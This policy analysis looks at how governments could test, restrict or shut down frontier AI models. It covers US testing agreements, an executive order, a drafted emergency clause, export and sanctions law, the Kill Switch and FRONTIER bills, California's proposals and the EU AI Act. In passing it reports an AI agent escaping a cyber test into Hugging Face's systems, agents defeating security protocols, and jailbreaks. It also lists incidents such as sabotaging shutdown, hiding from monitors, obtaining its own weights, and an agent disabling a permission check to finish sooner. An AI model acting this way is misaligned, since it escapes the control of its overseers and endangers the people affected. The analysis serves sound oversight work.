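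CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. They provide for evaluation before release, assessment afterwards and "voluntary product improvements", according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and the agreements support testing in classified environments. NIST also said the government had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the Commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson confirmed that Anthropic and OpenAI had "updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. NIST announced the old and new agreements without releasing their texts, so outsiders can't tell what changed, when the agreements expire or how a company can leave.

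Access after release would save time in an emergency, because the institute could start testing without first negotiating for the model. Developers often give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, which lets evaluators see the worst that a jailbreak could expose. But to find out whether a reported jailbreak works, evaluators also need the version that the public uses, with its current filters.

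The voluntary approach has led to repairs. NIST (2025) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had described concrete security improvements resulting from CAISI's evaluations, carried out with UK AISI. A company has good reason to repair a flaw that a friendly tester finds, but much less reason to withdraw its best product over a finding it disputes. The public record of these agreements contains no example of such a withdrawal.

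The agreements seem to have played little part when such a dispute arose in June. CAISI is meant to be the industry's main government contact for testing, but cabinet members dealt with Anthropic directly, and CAISI's best-documented work came only during the repairs.

### The British and Australian memoranda

Britain has published the full text of three memoranda between developers and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), UK AISI's parent department. Much of each memorandum covers public services, science or infrastructure, and a short passage covers security.

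Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides will continue their joint research on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems. The wording is looser in DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), under which cooperation "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information. Both documents mention existing partnerships with UK AISI but don't set out their terms, including when the institute gets a model or what it may do with it.

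Google DeepMind went further in December 2025 and promised UK AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides will also exchange information on the models' real-world effects and on emerging security risks. The same day, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) announced a research memorandum between the company and the institute, which had tested the company's models since November 2023. The research includes monitoring how models reason and studying how they affect users' wellbeing.

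Australia signed a similar memorandum with Anthropic in April 2026. The text published by the Australian Government (2026) provides for technical exchanges with the country's AI Safety Institute and is "not intended to have legal effect".

| Agreement | Before release | After release | In an emergency | Legal force | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US with Anthropic and OpenAI, 2024, since revised | Access to major new models | Continued access, joint research, safety feedback | Nothing announced | Not legally binding in 2024 | Not announced |
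| US with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, May 2026 | Evaluations, often with safeguards reduced | Further assessment, voluntary improvements | Nothing announced | Voluntary | Not announced |
| UK with Anthropic, February 2025 | Joint research; no access term | Joint research; no access term | No term | Not legally binding | None given |
| UK with OpenAI, July 2025 | Possible information sharing; no access term | Possible information sharing; no access term | No term | Not legally binding | None given |
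| UK with Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Priority access to frontier models, timing not given | Information on effects and emerging risks | No term | Not legally binding | 36 months after last signature |
| Australia with Anthropic, April 2026 | Technical exchanges; no access term | Technical exchanges; no access term | No term | No legal effect intended | None given |

The missing end dates matter less because either side can abandon a non-binding memorandum at any time, including during an emergency, and lose only the other side's goodwill.

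### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models on June 2, 2026, ten days before Lutnick's letter to Anthropic. Its full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities, and to design a voluntary framework with developers. (It also set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.)

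The NSA director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting other officials. Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners.

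Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) notes that the 30-day period runs before a model's limited release. Journalists have often described it as running before the later public release. If a developer plans to give a model to trusted partners on October 1 and to the public on November 1, the government could have it from September 1, two months before the public does. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would still be within the order's terms.

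State laws in California, New York and Illinois define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A developer can calculate that itself, but it has to ask the government whether a model meets a classified threshold. There is a fair argument for secrecy, since a published test could show foreign governments what the NSA can measure and let developers train models to score just below the line. But in an emergency, the engineer on duty may not know whether her model is covered. The classified threshold also concerns only cyber abilities, so a model that helped people make biological weapons could fall outside it.

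Under the order, agencies cannot use the section on frontier models as authority to require a licence, clearance or permit for new models. But another section preserves their existing legal powers, so Commerce could require Anthropic to get an export licence ten days later without contradicting the order. The order also gives companies no right that they can enforce against the government in court.

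Joining the framework is voluntary, and in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues found no penalty in the order for developers that decline. They warned, however, that these developers could be at a disadvantage when seeking government contracts or early access to other developers' models.

The order has almost no provisions for a model already in wide use. Its framework covers what happens before release. It includes no procedure for dangers found afterwards and no mention of restricting or withdrawing a model.

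### The unpublished framework

The final framework might contain more, but the public can't check. A White House official said in early August that the framework was complete by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, and the official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

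On August 4, officials went through the document with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the government had no plans to publish it, and quoted Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objecting to "secret, voluntary rules". Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that week that smaller AI labs were also unhappy. They have fewer people in Washington who could find out informally what the government expects.

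The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and in October. By then, Conner (2026) was asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered, who could read it and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to UK AISI because, if the framework restricts sharing, Google DeepMind's promise of priority access could be worth much less for covered models, and British officials would have to respond to a jailbreak in one of those models without having tested it.

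The administration's next agreement with developers, on audits and internal controls, was the four-point "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed in September. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described it as a continuation of self-regulation. In December, the signatories, with SpaceX now listed instead of xAI, agreed to form internal safety teams, hire external auditors and announce a timeline for technical safety controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, noted that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

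None of these five commitments concerns withdrawing a model, though companies could use them to prepare for it. A switch that ends access to the model through every route is a technical safety control, so it could go on the December timeline. An auditor could then check that it works.

### Anthropic's commitments of June 30

On the day Commerce lifted its controls, Anthropic made more specific promises about information. It committed to early access, notification, joint research and a common industry standard.

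Anthropic promises to give designated government partners access, before broad release, to models that "materially advance the capability frontier in areas relevant to national security". The partners will be able to test both the models and their safeguards, with company staff working alongside them. Including the safeguards improves on the executive order's text, which mentions only the models. But Anthropic did not say how many days the testers would get or who decides whether a model advances the frontier.

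When somebody identifies a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, the company will "quickly investigate, triage, and notify appropriate government counterparts." It will also share the new safeguards it builds in response, so that the government can test them independently. That would help with restoration, where the two sides lost most of their time in June. The warning could still come late, because "quickly" might mean an hour or a week, the company doesn't name the office it will notify, and the wording puts its own investigation first.

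Anthropic also promised joint research teams and computing capacity for government testing. It will work with officials and competitors on a shared, voluntary standard, although it wants binding regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. Separately, it said it was creating a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. That team would be a good place for a duty officer, provided it can act on the reports it receives.

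These commitments are voluntary, but the promise to notify overlaps with one of the conditions on which Lutnick lifted the controls, so breaking that promise could bring the controls back. The government published no promises in return, such as a promise to share its own evidence or to answer within a set time.

### Does any text promise withdrawal on request?

No agreement or commitment published so far obliges a developer to restrict, roll back or withdraw a model because a government asks. The closest is Anthropic's promise of immediate "preliminary mitigations" for the most severe jailbreaks, but Anthropic confirms the severity and chooses the measure.

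An unpublished agreement could contain such a promise. Anthropic's revised memorandum may have had one in June, but neither side mentioned one in public while they argued over whether the company had refused a fair request. This suggests that they had no agreed procedure, though the evidence is weak because both may have had reasons to keep quiet.

Both sides have reasons to avoid a clause on restricting or withdrawing a deployed model. A developer doesn't want to tell customers that an official can interrupt their service. A government that can already issue orders may see little point in accepting deadlines and duties to share evidence. The clause therefore has to let the government act quickly and give the developer some protection against a bad request.

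### A model emergency clause

The following clause is for an agreement between a testing institute and a developer. A private annex would hold model names, phone numbers, definitions and tests.

> The Company will list the hosted models this clause covers. It will make sure its contracts with customers and cloud companies allow it to restrict or withdraw those models immediately. Only holders of the government posts listed in the annex may make a request.

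A list of model names is better than a capability threshold because the engineer on duty can read it without a security clearance, though the company has to update it with every release. The annex authorises posts rather than individuals because people leave. Axios reported that CAISI's previous director, Collin Burns, was out after four days. The agreement includes the promise about contracts because a developer can't keep its commitments if AWS or another cloud company can leave the model running.

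> Each side will call the other within one hour of provisionally finding a severe danger, even if it has not finished investigating.

For cyberattacks, the annex could define "severe" as a provisional CJS-3 or an agent escaping the systems meant to contain it. Biology and other fields need their own definitions. The duty is only to make a phone call, so a false alarm does little harm. The call also lets the institute's testers start work while the company is still investigating. Officials have the same duty because they may hear of a danger first.

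> With each request, the Institute will send the prompts and answers that show the danger. If it must keep some of them secret, a named official will explain why in writing and show them to a cleared employee of the Company. Within one hour, the Company will accept, refuse with reasons or offer another measure that gives the same protection.

A firm promise to answer a government request is easier for a company to sign than a promise to obey it, and it prevents the worst outcome, in which officials wait for hours without knowing whether anyone is working on the problem. Officials can also learn from a written refusal what they would have to prove. One hour is too short for full testing, so the company may give a provisional answer and correct it later.

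> For the first 24 hours, the Company may not refuse if the Institute has reproduced the danger on the public version, has found no widely available tool that can do the same, and believes serious harm is likely before the two sides could settle their disagreement. The measure must be the lightest one that would prevent the harm.

This is the hardest part to agree on. A promise only to consider requests would add little to what companies do now, but if a company promised to withdraw a model whenever asked, officials could in effect order withdrawals without the legal limits that apply to orders. A compulsory one-day pause is a compromise. The clause requires the least restrictive measure because, in the earlier invented example, a day's unnecessary withdrawal would cost users about $119 million, while blocking only security questions for a day would cost them under $4 million.

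On the public evidence, Amazon's finding would probably not have triggered the pause in June. Given Anthropic's results with weaker models, the condition about other tools would not have been met unless CAISI's own tests contradicted those results. Officials worried about Fable 5's general abilities would have found that frustrating, but they would have learned within hours which condition their case did not meet, and they could still have turned to an order.

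An institute under political pressure may say it has reproduced a danger when it hasn't. Sending the company the prompts and answers is a partial safeguard, because its engineers can run the prompts themselves and record the result.

> The measure ends after 24 hours unless the Company agrees to extend it. An extension lasts at most seven days for a withdrawal or thirty days for a narrower measure, and the two sides may renew it twice. The Institute will test a repair within 48 hours of receiving it. If the Institute misses that deadline, the Company may restore access.

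After the first day, the government has to persuade the company or find a legal power to compel it. The 48-hour rule prevents an overworked institute from keeping a repaired model offline just by not replying, but it could also let a faulty repair through. The annex might therefore allow a single 48-hour extension if the institute's director explains the delay in writing.

> The Government will use this clause before issuing an order, unless a cabinet member explains in writing why the danger requires an immediate order. It will not penalise the Company, in contracts or any other dealings, for refusing a request.

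A testing institute can't make this promise for a whole government, so a cabinet member should sign as well. In the American case, that would probably be the Commerce secretary, though his signature might not bind the Pentagon. The UK's memorandum with Google DeepMind is a useful precedent because it provides that taking part will neither help nor harm the company when it competes for government business. A similar promise about refusals would be difficult to police, because officials can give other reasons for choosing another supplier, but a company could at least cite it.

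> Both sides will publish this clause when they sign it. Within 30 days of ending a measure, they will publish what they did, when and why, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

Publication lets customers plan for an interruption and lets smaller developers ask for the same terms. Phone numbers and technical thresholds can stay in the annex. The 30 days give engineers time to finish the repair before they write about it. If a measure lasts a long time, the two sides should publish an interim notice, because users could otherwise wait months for an explanation.

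> This clause binds both sides even if the rest of the agreement does not. Either side may leave with 90 days' notice, but must first complete any emergency procedure already under way. A side that breaks the clause will explain the breach in writing to the legislature's oversight committee within seven days.

Research cooperation can stay voluntary, as in the existing memoranda. The emergency terms should be binding, because each side will most want to ignore them when they matter. The notice period keeps a developer from leaving the agreement on the night of a request, and a government from leaving because it dislikes a refusal. A court would rarely act quickly enough to enforce a 24-hour pause, and a judge would struggle to set damages for a late phone call, so the practical penalty is having to explain the breach to legislators. Before anyone signs, lawyers should check that the institute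 has the power to make a binding contract. If it doesn't, its parent department should be the party to the clause.

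## Ordering instead of asking: legal powers in the United States

If a developer refuses a request to restrict or withdraw a model, or an agreed pause runs out before the two sides settle their dispute, the government needs legal power to order the restriction or withdrawal. Congress had not created such a power for AI by July 2026, leaving the technology subject to state laws and general-purpose statutes, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Several bills would change that, but none has become law. For now, federal officials have to rely on laws on exports, wartime supply and foreign sanctions, or persuade a judge to issue an order.

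### Export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before anyone sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. The department usually does this by publishing a list of controlled items, which applies to every exporter. It can act more quickly by sending a single company an "is-informed" letter, like the one Anthropic received in June. Officials can send one when they see an unacceptable risk that, for example, a foreign military intelligence agency will end up with the company's exports. Commerce doesn't have to publish the letter or invite comments. Its regulations also let officials give the notice orally if they follow up in writing within two working days.

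A binding order can reach a developer in minutes. Formally, the order only requires the company to apply for an export licence, but the Commerce Department decides whether to grant it, and wilfully exporting without one is punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

Under the same regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. For example, if an Indian citizen working in San Francisco reads controlled source code, her employer has exported it to India. The reasoning is that she could take the knowledge home. The rule normally exempts permanent residents and refugees, so a developer can't apply it by checking citizenship alone.

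Anthropic's customers could have compliance duties too, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. For instance, a customer's foreign employee might use a sales tool that automatically sends questions to the newest model, without knowing which model answers.

It is less clear whether a hosted model exports anything when it answers a question. The weights stay on the developer's servers, and the user receives only text. In several opinions from 2009 onwards, Commerce advised cloud companies that letting a foreign customer use software on a remote server did not by itself export the software. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. That rule concerned copies of the weights, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025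 that it would rescind it. A developer could argue from this history that a chat is not an export. The government could reply that some answers, such as working attack code, are themselves controlled technology. Anthropic's compliance with the June letter left the question open.

A company contesting such a letter has few options. The Administrative Procedure Act normally lets businesses ask a federal judge to overturn an agency's decision as arbitrary, but Congress exempted export controls from that part of the law. A developer can still argue that the letter violates the Constitution or goes beyond what the export statute allows, but either is harder to prove than arbitrariness. It can also appeal within the department to the undersecretary in charge of export controls, who in June was Jeffrey Kessler, a subordinate of the official who sent the letter. The undersecretary has to decide within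 a "reasonable time" and can leave the order in force meanwhile.

Export controls led to a domestic shutdown in June only because Anthropic could not tell which of its users were American. A developer that had verified every user's status could have complied by cutting off foreigners, and American criminals would have kept access. This power will become less useful for taking a model offline as developers get better at checking identities.

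### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president decide how companies allocate materials, services and facilities, and make them put defence orders ahead of other work. Its definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure. Officials could use the act to make a developer prioritise a government contract for testing a repair. They can also use it to demand information, as the Biden administration did in 2023 to seek safety test results from AI developers.

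The Defense Production Act is poorly suited to shutting down a model. Commerce Department regulations under the act allow officials to order a company to stop making a product or providing a service, but the allocation power exists to manage shortages. Officials would have to argue that the country lacked computing capacity for defence and that the model's users were taking too much of it. That could be true during a large cyberattack, but it has little to do with whether the model is dangerous. The criminal penalty for violating such an order is also small, up to $10,000 and a year in prison, and most of the act lapses unless Congress keeps renewing it.

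A company that obeys an order under the act is not liable for resulting damages, so customers could not sue it for interrupting their service. This provision would be worth copying into a shutdown law.

### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is the basis for most US sanctions. The president must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad. He can then block transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest. With a single executive order, he could forbid a developer from serving a hacking group or every user in a particular country.

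The act does not cover an American company's dealings with American users when no foreigner has an interest in them. Like an export control, an order under the act would end domestic access only if the developer couldn't separate American users from foreign ones. Congress also barred the president from using the act to restrict personal communications or "informational materials" such as books and films. In 2020, two federal courts relied on those exceptions to block restrictions on TikTok. A developer could argue that a chatbot's answers deserve the same protection. It could also challenge the order under the ordinary rules for contesting agency decisions, which the export statute does not allow.

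### Court injunctions

A federal judge can order a company to withdraw a model from all users. If the harm is imminent, the judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without first hearing from the company. The order lasts at most 14 days unless the judge extends it, and the company can ask the judge to lift it on two days' notice. A company that disobeys is in contempt of court, and the judge can impose fines that grow each day.

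An injunction is the only one of the four existing powers that clearly covers a domestic shutdown, and it requires the agency that wants the model offline to present its evidence to a judge. But the government has to show that the developer is probably breaking a law. The Federal Trade Commission could do so if a company had advertised safeguards that it didn't have. A developer that described its safeguards honestly, and then learned that someone had found a jailbreak, may have broken no law. The judge must also weigh the harm to users who would lose the service.

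Lawsuits usually come too late to be an emergency measure. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over cyberattacks by its agents, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). The suit came four months after the break-in at Hugging Face.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill on July 23 to create a dedicated power. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give that power to the secretary of homeland security, acting through the director of CISA.

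The bill covers AI systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices. A company is covered if it runs such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or API, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. This could include a cloud company that runs somebody else's model through a service such as Amazon Bedrock.

The revenue test may exclude the newest models. Fable 5, for example, came out in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. If "such technology" in the bill means the individual model, no new model would be covered until at least the January after its release. If it means a developer's whole family of models, Anthropic would probably qualify. CISA could settle the question when it updates the definitions by rule, which it would have 90 days after enactment to do.

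Within the same 90 days, CISA would have to require covered companies to maintain the ability to stop a model from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. It would also have to consider requiring graduated measures for when there is a credible risk of an incident, including slowing the model, disabling one capability, and moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. The bill calls this a "deployment-corrections framework", the term O'Brien and colleagues used for their own proposals. The duty to maintain the ability to restrict or stop a model may be the most valuable part of the bill, because a developer with that ability can also use it when the government only asks.

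Four kinds of event count as a "covered incident", provided they happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing":

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
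- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario. Examples include disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, changing its own safety restrictions and getting hold of its own weights.

The last category requires no minimum amount of harm. Suppose a bank asks an agent to fix a slow database, and the agent switches off a permission check to finish sooner. Nobody loses money, but the agent has altered a safety restriction without permission, so this could be a covered incident. Developers would have to report each such incident within 15 days, which could produce many reports.

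The secretary may order the company to take proportionate action once he determines, after consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, that an incident has occurred. The company must carry out the order, preserve the model's weights and records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. CISA must then verify compliance, for example by inspecting the company's premises. The secretary must report the incident and the order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline.

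The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If he doesn't answer within five days, the request counts as refused. The company can also ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. to review the order within 60 days of its issue, but the bill doesn't require the court to expedite its review. The bill also sets no expiry date for the order and doesn't require the secretary to tell the company what would get it lifted, so the problems that prolonged the June suspension could easily recur.

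A company that breaks the general rules could pay up to $2 million a day, and one that violates an emergency order up to $20 million a day. Even the larger fine may not be enough to deter a developer, since one that earned $20 billion a year from a model would take in about $55 million a day by leaving it running. The secretary would also have to give notice and hold a hearing before imposing the fine, although the attorney general could go to court sooner.

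There is also a loophole for violations caused by technical defects, which don't count if the company corrects them within 30 days of discovering them. If a developer's switch failed during an emergency and engineers repaired it three weeks later, the developer could argue that it had not broken the law.

### Fable 5 and Hugging Face under the bill

The bill probably would not have authorised the Fable 5 suspension. The government feared that people would misuse the model, while the bill mainly covers models that act against their developers' wishes. The government's one respectable argument would have been that a jailbroken model disobeys its developer's instructions in a high-stakes setting. But the only confirmed use of the jailbreak was by Amazon's researchers, who were testing the model, and the bill excludes testing. A Chinese-linked group was also reportedly suspected of using the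 technique, and that use would have fallen outside the exclusion if officials could have supported the suspicion.

The bill also would not have protected Anthropic from the letter it received. It leaves other powers in place, so Commerce could still have used export controls.

It is less clear whether the bill would cover the Hugging Face incident, even though the incident looks like exactly what the sponsors had in mind. Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* that Lieu described the bill as a response to an AI model that had "gone rogue". But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out two obstacles, that the breach began inside a structured test and that it involved a model OpenAI had not offered to anyone. The timing may explain the mismatch, since the draft is dated July 13, three days before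 Hugging Face announced the attack and eight days before OpenAI admitted its part.

CISA could answer the first objection by pointing to the bill's definition of red-teaming, which requires a controlled environment. OpenAI's test stopped being controlled when the agents reached the internet, and Hugging Face's production systems were never part of it. OpenAI could reply that the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. I expect a court would have some sympathy with CISA, because otherwise a company could escape the law by calling an experiment a test. Congress could remove the doubt by writing the bill so that the exclusion ends when a system leaves its test environment.

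The second objection is harder to overcome. An order covering only GPT-5.6 Sol, the released model behind some of the agents, would have interrupted service for its customers and left the more dangerous model available inside OpenAI.

In both cases the secretary would have had to wait until an incident "has occurred". If an intelligence agency learned that a group planned to use a jailbreak against hospitals, he could not order anything before the attack on that ground alone. The graduated measures for a "credible risk" only describe what a company might have to be able to do, and do not let the secretary order it to act on that risk.

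The bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, after which the sponsors would have to introduce a new bill. A new version might have better prospects because House Democrats elected Lieu chair of their caucus on November 18 and will control the House from January.

### The FRONTIER Act

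A second bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the secretary of commerce act before anybody is hurt. The secretary could suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model could do so by helping with a weapon, committing a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

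An order could cover particular users, uses or routes of access, so the secretary could restrict a model without withdrawing it entirely. It would bind the developer's affiliates and anyone who knowingly helps them violate it, which could include a cloud company. It could also cover development and internal use. After the Hugging Face break-in, Commerce might have stopped OpenAI's cyber tests without restricting the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol, if it could show that another escape threatened damage on that scale.

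The secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger was too urgent for that, he could issue a provisional order at once, with written reasons for skipping that step. Every order must describe the danger, the restrictions, the conditions for lifting them and any repair that would be enough. If the developer meets those conditions, the secretary must rescind the order. He has 14 days to answer a request to do so.

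The bill would have made the June action harder to justify. Amazon's finding fell far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, although a provisional order requires only a preliminary determination. Anthropic's tests on weaker models would have partly helped its case, because assistance with a cyber weapon counts only if it is "not publicly available", and anyone could get similar answers from those models. But the bill's separate exception for public information doesn't apply if the only other sources are AI models.

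A developer could demand a hearing within 10 days of a provisional order. Commerce would have to show the developer all the information behind the order and prove that the evidence was adequate. But the decision could take another 30 days, and courts could hear only constitutional claims until Commerce issued a final order. A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. A final order lasts up to 90 days, and the secretary can renew it by making a new finding on the current facts.

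The following table assumes that officials used each power on Friday, June 12, and that the developer challenged the order the next day.

| Power | Deadline for deciding the challenge | Order ends unless officials extend or replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Export control letter | A "reasonable time" | No date |
| Temporary restraining order without notice | As promptly as justice requires, after notice on June 15 | June 26 |
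| AI Kill Switch Act | June 18 | No date |
| FRONTIER Act, provisional order | July 13 | July 20 if the decision comes on July 13 |

The actual controls ended on June 30. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer might not have had its hearing by then, which is a serious weakness in an otherwise careful procedure. The Kill Switch Act's five-day deadline is much better, but the secretary can let it pass without writing anything. Congress could combine the shorter deadline with the duty to show the evidence, and a withdrawal of a widely used model could lapse after a week instead of 45 days.

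The FRONTIER Act would also make its procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could ask a court to block an order that bypassed the procedure. The June letter might still have survived a challenge, depending on how a judge read Lutnick's reasons. He cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models, and Commerce could have argued that this was a different ground from imminent catastrophic risk.

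Violating an order could bring fines of $10 million a day, half the Kill Switch Act's maximum. But anyone who wilfully violates one could also go to prison for up to 10 years, which an executive may fear more than a fine on the company.

Two smaller provisions would help in emergencies where no order is issued. Large developers would have to give Commerce three named contacts and keep their details current. The bill doesn't require any of the contacts to answer at night, but the list would be the beginning of a directory. The independent auditors that the largest developers must hire would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours of concluding that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

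The bill, H.R. 9925, has not passed, and its sponsors are still revising it. It grew out of a June discussion draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. According to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026), the House Democrats' AI commission did not support that draft, while the Republican majority leader wanted to override more state law. On November 19, Trahan published a summary of a revision that would leave in place state laws that are more protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that no new bill text had been released.

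### The Senate draft

Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were negotiating a separate bill in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised the terms, which Reuters had learned from aides and others close to the talks. Developers would have a duty to design their most advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court.

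A power to block a release may not help with a model that millions of people already use. Such a power would have applied to Fable 5 on June 8, but perhaps not on June 12. As of September 14, the senators had not published a text and were still discussing how much power the government should have. Cruz said in September that his committee might hold a session to amend and vote on a bill.

### California's recommendations

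California may legislate before Congress does. On November 18, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations for a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Developers would have to prepare a shutdown protocol and have it verified, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Lost Coast Outpost reports that the state would use the power when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system, and that developers would have to show they can shut down their models.

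Allowing an order only after a company refuses a request gives companies a reason to cooperate. It could also waste time unless the law sets a deadline after which silence counts as a refusal. The one-hour deadline in the model emergency clause would work here too. The recommendations would cut the time for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, making the state more likely to learn of a danger in time for an order to help.

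Newsom vetoed a kill switch in 2024 but revived the idea in September 2026 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). His reasons, given in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), include AI agents that worked together to defeat security protocols and apparent attempts to use AI to make biological weapons. The order also counts 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies as based in California, so the state has more practical leverage than most national governments.

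A state order that covered only users in California would not stop people elsewhere from using the model to attack Californian hospitals. If the order covered everyone, California would be cutting off the rest of the country, and the developer would probably argue that only Congress can regulate interstate trade on that scale. Federal agencies might also want the model to stay available to defenders while California wanted it offline.

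The FRONTIER Act as introduced might not prevent this conflict. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but it doesn't mention emergency shutdowns. Its rule about exclusive procedures binds only federal officials. California could therefore lose its 48-hour reporting rule but keep its shutdown power, unless a court found that the power conflicted with the federal system as a whole.

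None of California's proposals is law yet. Legislators can start introducing bills on December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them to enact "real shutdown authority".

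## Legal powers in the European Union, Britain and Asia

Most frontier developers are American, so other governments have little control over their staff or servers. These governments can still decide whether a company may offer a model to people in their territory. The European Union has the most explicit power of this kind, while Britain has no power designed for the purpose.

### The EU's power to restrict, withdraw or recall

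The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce those duties on August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Amendments to the Act that summer delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 or August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The amendments did not change the power to withdraw a model. An older grace period still gives developers until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act. This grace period covers GPT-4o but not Fable 5.

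Under *Article 93* of the Act, the European Commission may "request" that a developer comply with certain duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The request works as an order because, under *Article 101*, a developer that deliberately or negligently fails to comply faces the same fines as for other breaches of the Act. The maximum fine for a large developer is 3 percent of annual turnover, or about 11 days' revenue.

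In EU product law, withdrawal stops further supply, while recall also covers products that customers already have. For a hosted model the difference is small, because each answer comes from the developer's servers. To end all access, the Commission should ask for both.

The full route has six steps.

1. The Commission requests information and sets a deadline. The European Commission's *Article 91* requires it to give its legal basis and purpose, and to mention the fines for false or incomplete answers.
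2. The AI Office evaluates the model after consulting a board of member states. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, it can do so if the information was insufficient or if it is investigating a large-scale risk.
3. The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the developer.
4. The developer may offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.
5. If that isn't enough, the Commission requests a measure.
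6. If the developer doesn't comply, the Commission sends it preliminary findings, hears its reply and can impose a fine.

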